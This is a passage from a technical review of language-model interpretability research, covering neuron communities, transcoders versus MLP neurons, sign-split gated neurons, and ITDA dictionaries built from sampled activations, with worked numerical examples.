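The last test rules out layers that don't matter for the prompt. If the model can do without a layer's MLP, keeping any handful of its neurons will preserve the prediction.

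### Six neurons for "an"

One community controls which words can follow the article "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 75%. Without the community, the top prediction is "crucial", which would need "a" instead of "an".

Shilov and colleagues tested six of the community's neurons, each in a different layer from 2 to 14, on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an". These included prompts on which the community hadn't passed the three tests. Setting the six neurons to zero gave a median divergence of 4.99, which would reduce the probability of a token the model had been certain of to less than 1%. Setting six random neurons to zero had almost no effect.

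When Shilov and colleagues instead removed all 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers except these six and four always-on ones, the median divergence was only 0.053. Removing the six as well raised it to 3.15. This is lower than the 4.99 for removing the six alone, perhaps because the other neurons in those layers push the model towards words that don't fit "an".

The model can still make some predictions without the six neurons. For instance, it can predict "example" after "to give you an" because the phrase is so common.

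The six neurons are also partly interchangeable. Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 subsets on 100 prompts, again removing the other MLP neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones. The neurons are named here by their layers:

| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
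| None | 4.56 |

Removing all six neurons ruins the prediction, but a researcher who removed them one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Removing even the neuron in layer 14, which has the strongest effect by itself, hardly changes the prediction, because the others make up for its absence. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting".

Many sets of neurons also worked about equally well in the pruning studies, but in those studies the next layer's weights had changed to suit the neurons that remained. In this experiment the weights are the original ones, so all six neurons do make the model more likely to predict words that begin with a vowel. The experiment can't identify a single smallest circuit, because several pairs do nearly as well as the whole group.

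Other communities are less redundant. One community of seven neurons helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence for this community from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How much of the model's behaviour do these groups cover?

On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share falls to 8.7% when the same community must pass in at least four layers, and to 3.3% when it must pass in at least twelve. Much of this coverage comes from very small communities, since those with at most 16 neurons explain at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

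"Explained" is a modest claim here, because the attention heads and the MLPs outside the tested layers still work normally. Even when a community passes in twelve layers, the MLPs in the other 20 are untouched.

Some of the coverage could also be luck, because Shilov and colleagues list the layers in which a community has neurons, test the community on every unbroken stretch of that list, and count any success. To estimate how much was luck, they shuffled the neurons among communities, keeping the number of neurons each community has in each layer the same. In an experiment with one million prompts, the shuffled communities covered 2.9% of prompts and the real ones 9.9%, so most of the coverage depends on which neurons are grouped together.

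Selecting neurons by their effect instead of the size of their activation made a large difference in the same experiment. When Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by activation alone, the communities covered only 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled communities. Multiplying each activation by the size of the neuron's output weights hardly helped. The size of a neuron's activation seems to be a poor guide to its effect in real text, as in the example with "is" and "are".

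The behaviours that these communities explain are mostly simple. Shilov and colleagues had a language model sort the communities found at one level of detail, which explained at most 5.7% of all the prompts:

| Behaviour | Share of the explained prompts | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases, such as "each other" | 31% | 42% |
| Suppressing a particular word | 20% | 20% |
| Formatting | 19% | 9% |
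| Grammar | 15% | 3% |
| Completing a word | 6% | 8% |
| Vocabulary of one topic | 3% | 9% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3% | 4% |
| Anything else | 3% | 5% |

Prompts labelled as retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic and recalling facts, make up less than 0.2% of all prompts. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may be inaccurate or too broad. But if they are roughly right, this survey offers little support for extending the Dallas result to reasoning in general.

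The low coverage doesn't prove that the remaining predictions depend on thousands of neurons. The method finds common behaviours more easily than rare ones. At each level of detail, it assigns a neuron to only one community, although a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. It also examines only the last token of each prompt, so it would miss any group of neurons that spans several positions. In "2+5=", for example, some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 where they occur, before others combine them at the equals sign. Arora and colleagues score neurons at every token, but have applied their method only to tasks chosen in advance.

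## What do learned dictionaries add to the neurons?

Learned dictionaries add features for specific things that no single neuron isolates, such as common two-word phrases. They also reproduce a layer's output more accurately than neurons do when only a few units are active. But in the later layers of several language models, about half of a transcoder's active features are close copies of single neurons, and it isn't clear how many of the others correspond to anything in the network.

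The usual argument for dictionaries is that they can give each of the things a polysemantic neuron responds to its own atom, which should be easier to explain. Automated scores have supported this. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) cites work by Paulo and colleagues in which learned features scored higher than neurons, and transcoders higher than SAEs. But a gated neuron has some activation on almost every token, while only a few dozen atoms of an SAE are usually active at once. Some of the difference in scores could therefore come from sparsity rather than from the directions.

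### Neurons scored as if they were an SAE

An MLP already has the form of an SAE, with the neurons' activations as the code and each neuron's down-projection weights (its output vector) as an atom. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki et al., 2025) uses this similarity to evaluate neurons on *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a set of tests designed for SAEs.

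They tested the neurons as they are, and again with only the ten largest activations on each token, setting the rest to zero. The second version differs from column subset selection, because the ten neurons change from token to token. These are the results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Units | Automated interpretability | Probing | Absorption | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
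| Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| All neurons | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten neurons per token | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Neurons of an untrained model | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The probing scores come from the sparse probing test that Korznikov and colleagues also used. Lower absorption is better. Absorption occurs when a feature misses arbitrary cases that other features cover instead. For example, a feature for words starting with S might miss 5% of them.

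Keeping ten neurons per token closes most of the gap in automated interpretability, so sparsity seems to explain much of the SAE's advantage. On Llama 3.1 8B, ten neurons scored 0.81 and the SAE scored 0.82. But the ten neurons lose a lot of information. They explain only 16% of the variance in the Gemma layer's output, and they score lower on probing than an untrained model.

Several of these tests barely distinguish good units from bad ones. In the interpretability test, a language model has to say which of 14 texts activate a unit, and only two do. A judge that always answered "inactive" would score 0.86, higher than anything in the table. The neurons' near-perfect absorption scores are also weak evidence, because untrained neurons do almost as well. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen random parts score only 3% to 8% lower than fully trained ones on probing with five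 units.

The SAE had a larger lead on a test of how well ablating 20 units removes an unwanted association, such as the one between gender and profession. It scored 0.17, compared with 0.04 for all neurons. Ye and colleagues give this result little weight because the scores vary widely with the number of ablated units.

One author also judged 50 units of each kind without knowing their origin, and found a pattern in 27 transcoder features, 15 SAE features, 14 ordinary neurons and 18 neurons under the top-ten rule. The transcoder's lead came mostly from surface patterns, such as a particular word or punctuation mark. For broader concepts, such as topics, all four counts were between 8 and 11. With one rater and samples this small, the SAE and the neurons are effectively tied.

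Ye and colleagues then looked for transcoder features and neurons with similar output vectors. Only 3.2% of the transcoder's features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with some neuron, and 66% had none above 0.3 with any neuron. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had split neurons into simpler parts or learned features that the MLP doesn't have. But they found a recognisable pattern in 23 of 50 neurons that closely matched a feature, compared with 9 of 50 that had no match. A matching transcoder feature may therefore help researchers choose which neurons to study.

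### Two features in every gated neuron

A gated neuron's positive and negative activations can mean different things. Ye and colleagues described each neuron using only the texts that gave it a positive activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski split each neuron into two features, one for each sign.

The reason lies in how the gate and the value combine. The activation is SiLU(g) · u, where g is the gate and u is the value. SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. Suppose that the gate reads the first coordinate of the input and the value reads the second:

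| Input | Activation |
|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 8.6 |
| (3, −3) | −8.6 |
| (−3, 3) | −0.4 |
| (−3, −3) | 0.4 |

The neuron responds strongly to two perpendicular directions, with positive activations for one and negative activations for the other. If the weights that produce the gate (w_gate) and the value (w_up) are about equally large, these directions are w_gate + w_up for positive activations and w_gate − w_up for negative ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these, up to sign, the neuron's effective encoders. In their example from Gemma 3 4B, strong positive and strong negative activations are about equally common.

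To apply this to column selection, we split each column into its positive and negative parts. A neuron with the column (5, −4, 0) becomes (5, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), and we can select and label each part separately. Without the split, a neuron that is positive for one thing and negative for another looks polysemantic.

The sign of a gated neuron is arbitrary, as an earlier section explained, but flipping it only swaps the two halves. Rescaling is a bigger problem, because multiplying w_up by ten and dividing the output vector by ten leaves the neuron's effect unchanged but makes w_gate + w_up point almost entirely along w_up. The effective encoder is therefore a good description only when the gate and the value have similar scales after training.

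### Transcoder features that copy a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared these half-neurons with the features of 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder (the direction it reads) has high cosine similarity with one of a neuron's effective encoders and its decoder (the vector it adds to the output) has high cosine similarity with that neuron's output vector, ignoring signs.

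The cosine threshold for matching a feature to a neuron is usually 0.6 or 0.7. Chance can't explain such a close match, but a feature with a cosine of 0.7 has only about half its squared length along the neuron's direction. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features form a visibly separate cluster.

The table gives their share of the dictionary and of all feature activations, with a threshold of 0.7. "Early" and "late" are averages over the first and second halves of each model's layers. The Gemma 3 figures come from the sparser transcoders.

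| Model | Share of features, early → late | Share of activations, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.1% → 3.6% | 27% → 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.6% → 7.2% | 22% → 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.5% → 10.7% | 12% → 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.9% → 17.7% | 22% → 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% → 3.8% | 26% → 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 6.5% → 9.4% | 46% → 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% → 31.1% | 24% → 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 23.9% → 21.7% | 43% → 35% |

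Neuron features are usually a small part of the dictionary, but they account for much of its activity because they are active, on average, more than ten times as often as the other features. In 7 of the 13 transcoders, they account for at least half of the activations in late layers. This also explains much of the contrast with the results of Ye and colleagues, who counted features without weighting them by activity and used a stricter threshold. Their search would also have missed decoders that point opposite to a neuron's output vector.

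At one layer about two-thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model, with a threshold of 0.6, neuron features rise from 5.9% of the dictionary in the 1B model to 37.1% in the 27B model. Their share of activations rises from 57.9% to 82.8%. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute their growing share of the dictionary to the number of neurons, which increases with model size while the transcoders stay at 262,144 features. The 27B model has about 97,000 neuron features for 43,008 half-neurons at this layer, so some half-neurons must have more than one feature that copies them.

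Features that copy neurons are more selective than the neurons themselves. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature is active about a third as often as its neuron ranks among the 32 strongest. Splitting neurons by sign and ignoring their weaker activations achieves part of the same effect without any training.

In Gemma 3 4B, the share of activations from neuron features is near zero in the earliest layers and passes 50% around the middle of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful to copy. Single neurons should therefore be easier to interpret in later layers.

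Feucht and colleagues found 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the same selection rule to a transcoder with 131,072 features and found 87 features, 63 of them closely aligned with the neurons. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. This effect is slightly smaller than that of removing the 28 neurons, although it involves three times as many units.

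Removing only the 63 aligned features lowered accuracy to 75.2%, and removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artifacts of training. But removing the full set had a much larger effect than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 might be backups, like the redundant neurons for the word "an".

### Do the other features match anything in the MLP?

If a feature reflects something in the network, a second transcoder trained from a different random start should find it too. Many SAE features do not recur across training runs in this way. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted a feature as recurring if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a feature in the other run.

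| Dictionary size | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

The largest dictionary is about 30 times the size of the smallest but has only about twice as many recurring features. Its 22,000 recurring features are close in number to the layer's 20,480 half-neurons, but fewer than half of these features are neuron features.

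These are TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. JumpReLU transcoders, which learn a separate threshold for each feature, gave a different result. With 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurring features were something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these. Their claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP goes beyond this evidence.

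The instability of the TopK features may also come from incomplete training. The encoders of features that weren't neuron features had a median cosine of 0.48 with their own random starting points, and many were above 0.8. If two features learn the same direction but each keeps a cosine of 0.8 with a different random vector, their cosine with each other is only about 0.36, so they count as different in the test.

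When the transcoder's encoders started on neuron directions, 92% of its features ended training with an encoder whose cosine similarity to a neuron was above 0.5, compared with 11% from a random start. The transcoder also reached the same loss sooner. Very different dictionaries can therefore fit the layer about equally well, as different sets of columns could in the pruning studies.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared each transcoder with the MLP's Jacobian, a matrix that records how quickly every output coordinate changes with every input coordinate. For a transcoder, the Jacobian on a given token is the sum

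J = Σ dⱼeⱼᵀ

over the active features, where eⱼ is a feature's encoder and dⱼ its decoder. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone reached the same value, and the rest reached only about 0.05. In late layers, an equal number of the most active neurons did better than the full transcoder by 0.1 to 0.2.

This test suits neurons particularly well, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. Suppose two neurons always respond together, with perpendicular encoders e₁ and e₂ and perpendicular decoders d₁ and d₂. A single feature that reads e₁ + e₂ and writes d₁ + d₂ summarises them well on real inputs. But its Jacobian also contains d₁e₂ᵀ and d₂e₁ᵀ, which the MLP's lacks, so its cosine with the correct Jacobian is only 0.71. The result is good evidence that the other features don't follow the MLP's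 local computation, but they could still be useful summaries of its behaviour on real text.

The SVD gives an upper limit for this test, and Shabalin and Piotrowski report that the strongest neurons reach most of that limit. Using actual neurons instead of singular vectors therefore loses relatively little here, even though the singular vectors are chosen separately for every token.

### Reconstruction and prediction

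A dictionary should also be able to replace the layers it describes. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest half-neurons in each MLP, again choosing them separately for each token, and ran the model with these pruned layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the reconstruction error was larger than the variance of the layer's output, and the model's predictions changed a lot.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a matrix to correct each pruned layer's output. With this correction, the predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original model's than with transcoders, although the transcoders still reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. Adding a second matrix, which takes the layer's input, improved the neurons' reconstruction but not their KL divergence. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

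The comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because the matrices were trained directly for a low KL divergence. The transcoders got no such extra training, which might have improved them too.

The correction matrix also works like the refitted weights in pruning. Each kept neuron responds to the same inputs as before, but the matrix changes its output vector. For Gemma 3 4B, the matrix has about 6.6 million entries per layer, all of which help determine what a neuron contributes. The low KL divergence shows that a few neurons per token carry enough information to predict well, but a researcher who wants to trace those neurons' original effects should leave the matrix out.

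### Strong and weak activations

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether a neuron's strongest activations are typical of the rest. They showed a language model ten excerpts for each of two units and asked which unit another excerpt belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activations.

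A label based on top examples may therefore fit only a neuron's strongest activations. Reconstruction uses every entry in a column, so a selected column may contain much more than its label suggests. Researchers can limit the label to strong activations, but they then need to check that the weaker ones don't matter for the behaviour they are studying.

A transcoder feature can be a mixture of a few neurons, like a component from sparse PCA, and be easier to name than any of them. For example, when Gemma 3 4B has to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. The first responds to "red" and "transparent", the second to colour words, and the third to "red", "ted" and "teddy". One transcoder has a feature whose top examples contain only "red". Its decoder vector is close to 0.68 times the first neuron's output vector plus 0.38 times the second's, with small amounts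 of two others. This combination has a cosine of 0.85 with the decoder vector, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone.

### Common two-word phrases

Transcoders have their clearest advantage on specific combinations of words. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "public health", and looked for the best single unit to detect each one in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. They then checked whether the text that activated this unit most contained the phrase:

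| Model | Learned features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.7% | 0.6% |

The size of the advantage depends on the transcoder. The Qwen figure comes from a transcoder trained with an objective that also makes smaller parts of the dictionary work on their own. An ordinary TopK transcoder for the same model reached only 2.6%, though it detected the phrases about as accurately.

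Neurons also detected the phrases well, with a mean AUC of 0.988. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random text with the phrase above one without it. A neuron can reach this score by responding slightly more when the phrase is present, even if its strongest activations are on something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that neurons matched or beat transcoders on 113 other detection tasks, including sentiment and programming languages, but this doesn't show that these neurons represent those properties.

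Rare and specific concepts may therefore have no suitable column. More neurons seem to help. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP into many small ones and uses only a few of them per token. It has about 92,000 neurons per layer, nine times as many as Gemma 3 4B, and its neurons passed the phrase check in 20.1% of cases. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons, because these may mainly learn imperfect copies of the neurons.

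### Column scores for learned features

Selection methods can also be useful inside a dictionary. In A ≈ FD, each column of F holds one learned feature's activations, and *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) scores these columns during training. The method builds on the BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the strongest activations across a batch of tokens. To stop rare, very strong features from crowding out the others, it first selects a pool of high-scoring columns, then applies BatchTopK only to those features. The paper cites Mahoney and Drineas but scores columns by length or entropy instead of leverage, partly because these scores take less computation.

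A column's length doesn't favour frequent features in the way the paper intends. The paper claims that a feature with an activation of 10 on half the tokens scores higher than one with an activation of 100 on 5% of them. But the first has a mean squared activation of 50 and the second has one of 500, so the rarer feature has the longer column. The paper also treats length and squared length as separate scores, although both rank the columns identically.

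In one layer of Pythia-160M, small pools chosen by length improved probing and reduced absorption, but plain BatchTopK reconstructed the activations better. On artificial data with known features, the new method's training was unstable and its reconstructions were much worse, so Oozeer and colleagues could not yet test whether column scores help an SAE find the right features.

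## Can sampled activations serve as the dictionary?

A dictionary of sampled activations is quick to build and needs about a hundredth as much text as an SAE. It reconstructs the activations of some language models about as well as an early type of SAE, but does much worse on others. Each atom comes with a record of the text and token that produced it. Researchers can use these records to compare models, but a record can be misleading about what its atom responds to.

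### Describing an input by its similarity to others

The idea grew out of work on comparing networks. If we train the same network twice from different random starts, the two sets of activations may differ by a rotation, so we can't compare them coordinate by coordinate. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid the coordinates altogether. They choose some inputs as anchors and describe every other input by the cosine of the angle between its activation x and each anchor's activation:

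r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, aₘ))

Suppose that two anchors have the activations (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and that we want to describe the input (1, 2). The dot products are 1 and 2.2, and dividing by the lengths gives cosines of 0.45 and 0.98. If we rotate the space by 90 degrees, the anchors become (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6) and the input becomes (−2, 1). The dot products are still 1 and 2.2. For any rotation Q,

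(xQ)(aQ)ᵀ = xQQᵀaᵀ = xaᵀ

and the lengths don't change either, so the description stays the same. Multiplying all the activations by one number also cancels out. Adding a constant vector to every activation doesn't cancel, and neither does rescaling a single neuron.

The algebra covers exact rotations, but separately trained networks may differ in other ways. Moschella and colleagues assume that training preserves the angles, and they tested this on two sets of word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec. They described about 20,000 words by their similarity to 300 randomly chosen anchor words. The average cosine between a word's two embeddings was 0.01, compared with 0.86 between its two relative descriptions. Using the relative descriptions, a word's closest match in the other set was usually the same word.

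The match was looser for two image networks. An image's two descriptions had an average cosine of 0.97, but the correct image typically ranked third or fourth among the closest matches. A description can therefore have a high cosine and still be too vague to identify the input, although many of these images resemble one another because they come from only ten classes.

Relative descriptions also let parts of different networks work together. Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier on English product reviews, then gave it Spanish reviews encoded by a separate Spanish language model. With translated reviews as anchors, the classifier scored 83 out of 100 on the Spanish reviews, compared with 44 with ordinary activations. It scored 90 on English reviews.

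In the word-embedding test, choosing anchors more carefully gave results similar to choosing them at random. Moschella and colleagues suggest that looking at an anchor could reveal what its entry in the description means, but they didn't test this. With 300 anchors, each word has 300 mostly nonzero entries, which is too many for a person to read.

### Building a dictionary one activation at a time

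ITDA, the method that Leask and colleagues developed, uses only a few stored activations to describe each new one. Its name stands for inference-time decomposition of activations. It finds the coefficients with matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing:

1. Compute the dot product between each atom and the part of the activation that still needs explaining. Every atom has length 1.
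2. Take the atom with the largest dot product, ignoring signs, and use the dot product as its coefficient.
3. Subtract that multiple of the atom, and repeat until the allowed number of steps runs out.

With the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the input (1, 2), this gives

| Step | Atom | Coefficient | What remains | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | (1, 2) | 5 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) | 0.16 |
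| 2 | (1, 0) | −0.32 | (0, 0.24) | 0.0576 |

ITDA starts the dictionary with some common activations, then goes through a collection of texts and tries to rebuild each new activation from the current atoms. If the squared error exceeds a chosen threshold, it scales the activation to length 1, adds it as an atom, and records the text and token it came from. With a threshold of 0.1, ITDA would add the input (1, 2) if it could use only one atom to rebuild each activation, but not if it could use two.

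A lower threshold produces a larger dictionary and smaller errors. Building the dictionary requires no gradient descent and mostly consists of running matching pursuit many times.

The two atoms in the example could rebuild (1, 2) exactly, with coefficients of −0.5 and 2.5. Plain matching pursuit doesn't find these values in two steps because it never goes back to correct the first coefficient. Orthogonal matching pursuit finds them because it refits all the coefficients after each step. Leask and colleagues name the orthogonal version in their pseudocode for building the dictionary, but describe the plain one in their text and in a second piece of pseudocode. The choice can affect which activations enter the dictionary. With a threshold of 0.01 and two steps, only the plain version would add (1, 2).

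### Stored activations and CUR rows

A CUR decomposition also keeps actual rows, but it can use all of them to rebuild each activation. Two rows that point in different directions can therefore rebuild every activation in their plane, and a third row from that plane adds nothing. ITDA may still need the third row because it limits how many atoms it uses for each activation. Its dictionary can therefore have more atoms than the layer has dimensions, as an SAE's usually does. One ITDA dictionary for Llama 3.1 70B has 17,939 atoms for a layer with 8,192 dimensions.

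ITDA most resembles pivoted QR among the methods for selecting rows. Pivoted QR compares all the rows before each choice and takes the one with the largest remainder, while ITDA goes through the activations one at a time and takes any whose remainder exceeds the threshold. ITDA can therefore build the dictionary in one pass without storing the whole activation matrix.

ITDA has no error bound like those for CUR. Adding an atom can even increase the error on earlier activations. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Two steps of matching pursuit rebuild (1, 1, 0) exactly. If the activation (2, 2, 1) is then added, normalized to (⅔, ⅔, ⅓), matching pursuit picks this atom first for (1, 1, 0) because it is the closest single match. After two steps, the squared error is 0.21 instead of zero.

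### Reconstruction with a hundredth of the data

Leask and colleagues found that ITDA reached its best performance with about 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs they compared it with were trained on hundreds of millions. Building an ITDA dictionary for one layer of GPT-2 small took eight minutes on average, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE.

To measure accuracy, they put the rebuilt activations back into the model and computed

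(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

where H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the rebuilt activations and H₀ is its loss with the activations ablated. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction does no harm. If the normal loss is 3, the ablated loss is 10 and the rebuilt activations give 3.7, the score is 0.9.

On two small Pythia models, ITDA did better than the original ReLU SAEs but worse than the newer TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, it did substantially worse than the available SAEs. More text would probably not have helped much, since the dictionaries had already stopped improving.

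The poor result on Gemma is probably not due to matching pursuit, which can work well with learned atoms. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses matching pursuit as the encoder of an SAE, on the grounds that ordinary encoders, which compute all the coefficients in one pass, struggle when atoms point in similar directions. For example, the activation (0.6, 0.8) can be represented with only one of our two atoms, but its dot product with the other is 0.6. An encoder that used dot products as coefficients would activate both atoms, while matching pursuit subtracts the better match first, which leaves nothing for the other to represent.

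*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that, on Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with this encoder reconstruct activations better than the one-pass SAEs tested alongside them, but take much longer to train and do worse at sparse probing. ITDA uses the same kind of encoder with sampled atoms and reconstructs worse than ordinary SAEs on the same model, so the sampled atoms are more likely to be the weakness than the encoder.

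ITDA saves computation mainly in building the dictionary. An SAE encoder compares an activation with its features once, while ITDA's matching pursuit compares it with every atom at each step. With 40 steps, rebuilding an activation takes roughly 40 times as much computation as encoding it with an SAE of the same size.

Other methods now need about as little data as ITDA. *ICA Lens* (2026) fits directions with independent component analysis, using one million activations from each layer it studies. Collecting activations has also become easier for organisations with enough computing power. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes in *interpretability infra at frontier scale* how it collected 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in one night. That is about 2,500 times as many as ITDA used, though training an SAE on them would take further computation.

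### Matching layers between models

The atoms of an SAE are vectors in one model's activation space, so comparing SAEs from two models requires aligning the two spaces. ITDA dictionaries are easier to compare because each atom corresponds to a token in a text, and both models can process the same texts. Leask and colleagues measure similarity by dividing the number of text-and-token pairs that appear in both dictionaries by the number that appear in at least one. If two dictionaries have 100 atoms each and share 70, their similarity is 70/130, or 0.54.

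They tested the measure on five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, each trained from a different random start. For every layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy. The score is how often this was the layer at the same depth:

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| ITDA | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Relative representations | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Linear CKA | 0.69 | 0.61 |
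| SVCCA | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Linear regression | 0.16 | 0.07 |

CKA compares layers by which inputs have similar activations in each, and SVCCA finds correlated directions after an SVD. ITDA clearly beats both, but on GPT-2 small it is barely ahead of relative representations, which use random anchors. Most of its advantage over CKA and SVCCA there may come from describing a layer by actual inputs, and little from how it selects them.

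Leask and colleagues also combined the dictionaries from all the layers of each model. The similarity between combined dictionaries was 0.56 to 0.59 for copies of the same size and 0.46 to 0.47 for a small and a medium copy. Some of the overlap may come from the procedure. While the dictionary is still small, it reconstructs many activations poorly, so activations from the first texts are likely to be added as atoms whatever the model. This would raise every similarity, but it can't explain why layers at the same depth match best.

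We can make this comparison without understanding the atoms. If two layers need the same unusual inputs in their dictionaries, this is evidence that they arrange those inputs in similar ways.

### What an atom's source reveals

To find out whether people can understand the atoms, Leask and colleagues built dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B on a single consumer GPU. They described three atoms from layer 40 of the 70B model, which they acknowledged cherry-picking.

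An atom's source is sometimes a good guide to what the atom responds to. One atom comes from the word "How" at the start of a headline about a television series, and it responds to "How" in other texts. Its three strongest examples all begin with "Q:How" and have the same coefficient, 4.331, because an activation in this type of model depends only on the current token and the ones before it. Another atom comes from the word "surprising", and its strongest examples include "astounds" and "Surprising Reasons".

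The third atom comes from the word "a" on a web page offering homework help. Leask and colleagues found that its strongest examples were about helping students with homework, though a reader who saw only the token might think the atom responds to the indefinite article. They warn that labels can mislead in this way.

A sampled activation mixes all the features active at its token, so reading the whole page wouldn't settle the question. Suppose one feature for the word "a" points along (1, 0) and another for homework points along (0, 1). An activation that contains 0.6 of the first and 0.8 of the second becomes the atom (0.6, 0.8). A text about homework without the word "a" might produce the activation (0, 1), whose dot product with the atom is 0.8. An unrelated text with the word might produce (1, 0), whose dot product is 0.6. The atom therefore responds to both features, but more strongly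 to homework.

The evidence for the homework interpretation is rather weak. The two strongest examples repeat phrases from the web page that supplied the atom, so they probably come from that page or a copy of it. The third is about support for students, but the fourth is about helping businesses, and the fifth contains "a)" in a text about software libraries. The atom for "surprising" has better support because its strongest examples come from other texts.

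The source record is still useful because it is always correct about where an atom came from. An SAE feature has no such record, so a researcher has to start from the inputs that activate it. With ITDA, the source gives the researcher a first hypothesis to check against strong examples from other texts. Leask and colleagues didn't measure how often the source and those examples agree across a whole dictionary.

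A full decomposition is harder to read than a single atom. In one example, the model has read most of a sentence saying that aneurysms of the kidney artery represent a rare clinical condition. The atom with the largest coefficient comes from a title that mentions "two clinical cases", and several others come from medical texts. But the decomposition also includes atoms from sentences about a Lego set and a baked meal. Their coefficients are about a sixth of the largest, and it isn't clear what they contribute.

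### Negative coefficients

ITDA can give an atom a negative coefficient, which a standard SAE cannot do. A negative coefficient can correct an overshoot from an earlier step, so it does not necessarily indicate the absence or opposite of whatever the atom stands for. In the earlier example, the input (1, 2) has a positive first coordinate, yet the atom (1, 0) gets a coefficient of −0.32. The first step used enough of (0.6, 0.8) to bring the reconstruction's first coordinate to 1.32, and the second step subtracts the extra 0.32.

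The size of such a coefficient is also unreliable. After two steps, the squared error is only about 1% of the input's squared length, but the exact coefficient of the first atom would be −0.5. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) makes the general point that a sparse code with wrong coefficients gives a wrong account of which features are active, however accurate its reconstruction.

In the Llama case study, large negative coefficients made up only 0.000743% of the total, but Leask and colleagues found small coefficients, both negative and positive, difficult to interpret. They report that SAEs have the same problem. Their list for the sentence about aneurysms omits all coefficients below 0.0001, so it would not show any negative ones. The list has 24 atoms, although the method allowed up to 40.

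Negative coefficients can be meaningful if opposite directions stand for opposite properties. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a learned dictionary for anticorrelated features. Matching pursuit uses negative coefficients whenever they reduce the error, so a researcher would have to check whether each one is meaningful.

### Unusual inputs and the order of the texts

ITDA adds an activation to the dictionary when the existing atoms reconstruct it poorly, so it tends to collect unusual inputs. This helps it cover rare cases, but, like selection by leverage, it can also pick up an activation that nothing else resembles.

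ITDA also favours long activations, because its threshold applies to the absolute squared error. Scaling (1, 2) to (10, 20) would raise the error after two steps from 0.0576 to 5.76 without changing the direction. Measuring the error relative to the activation's length would avoid this.
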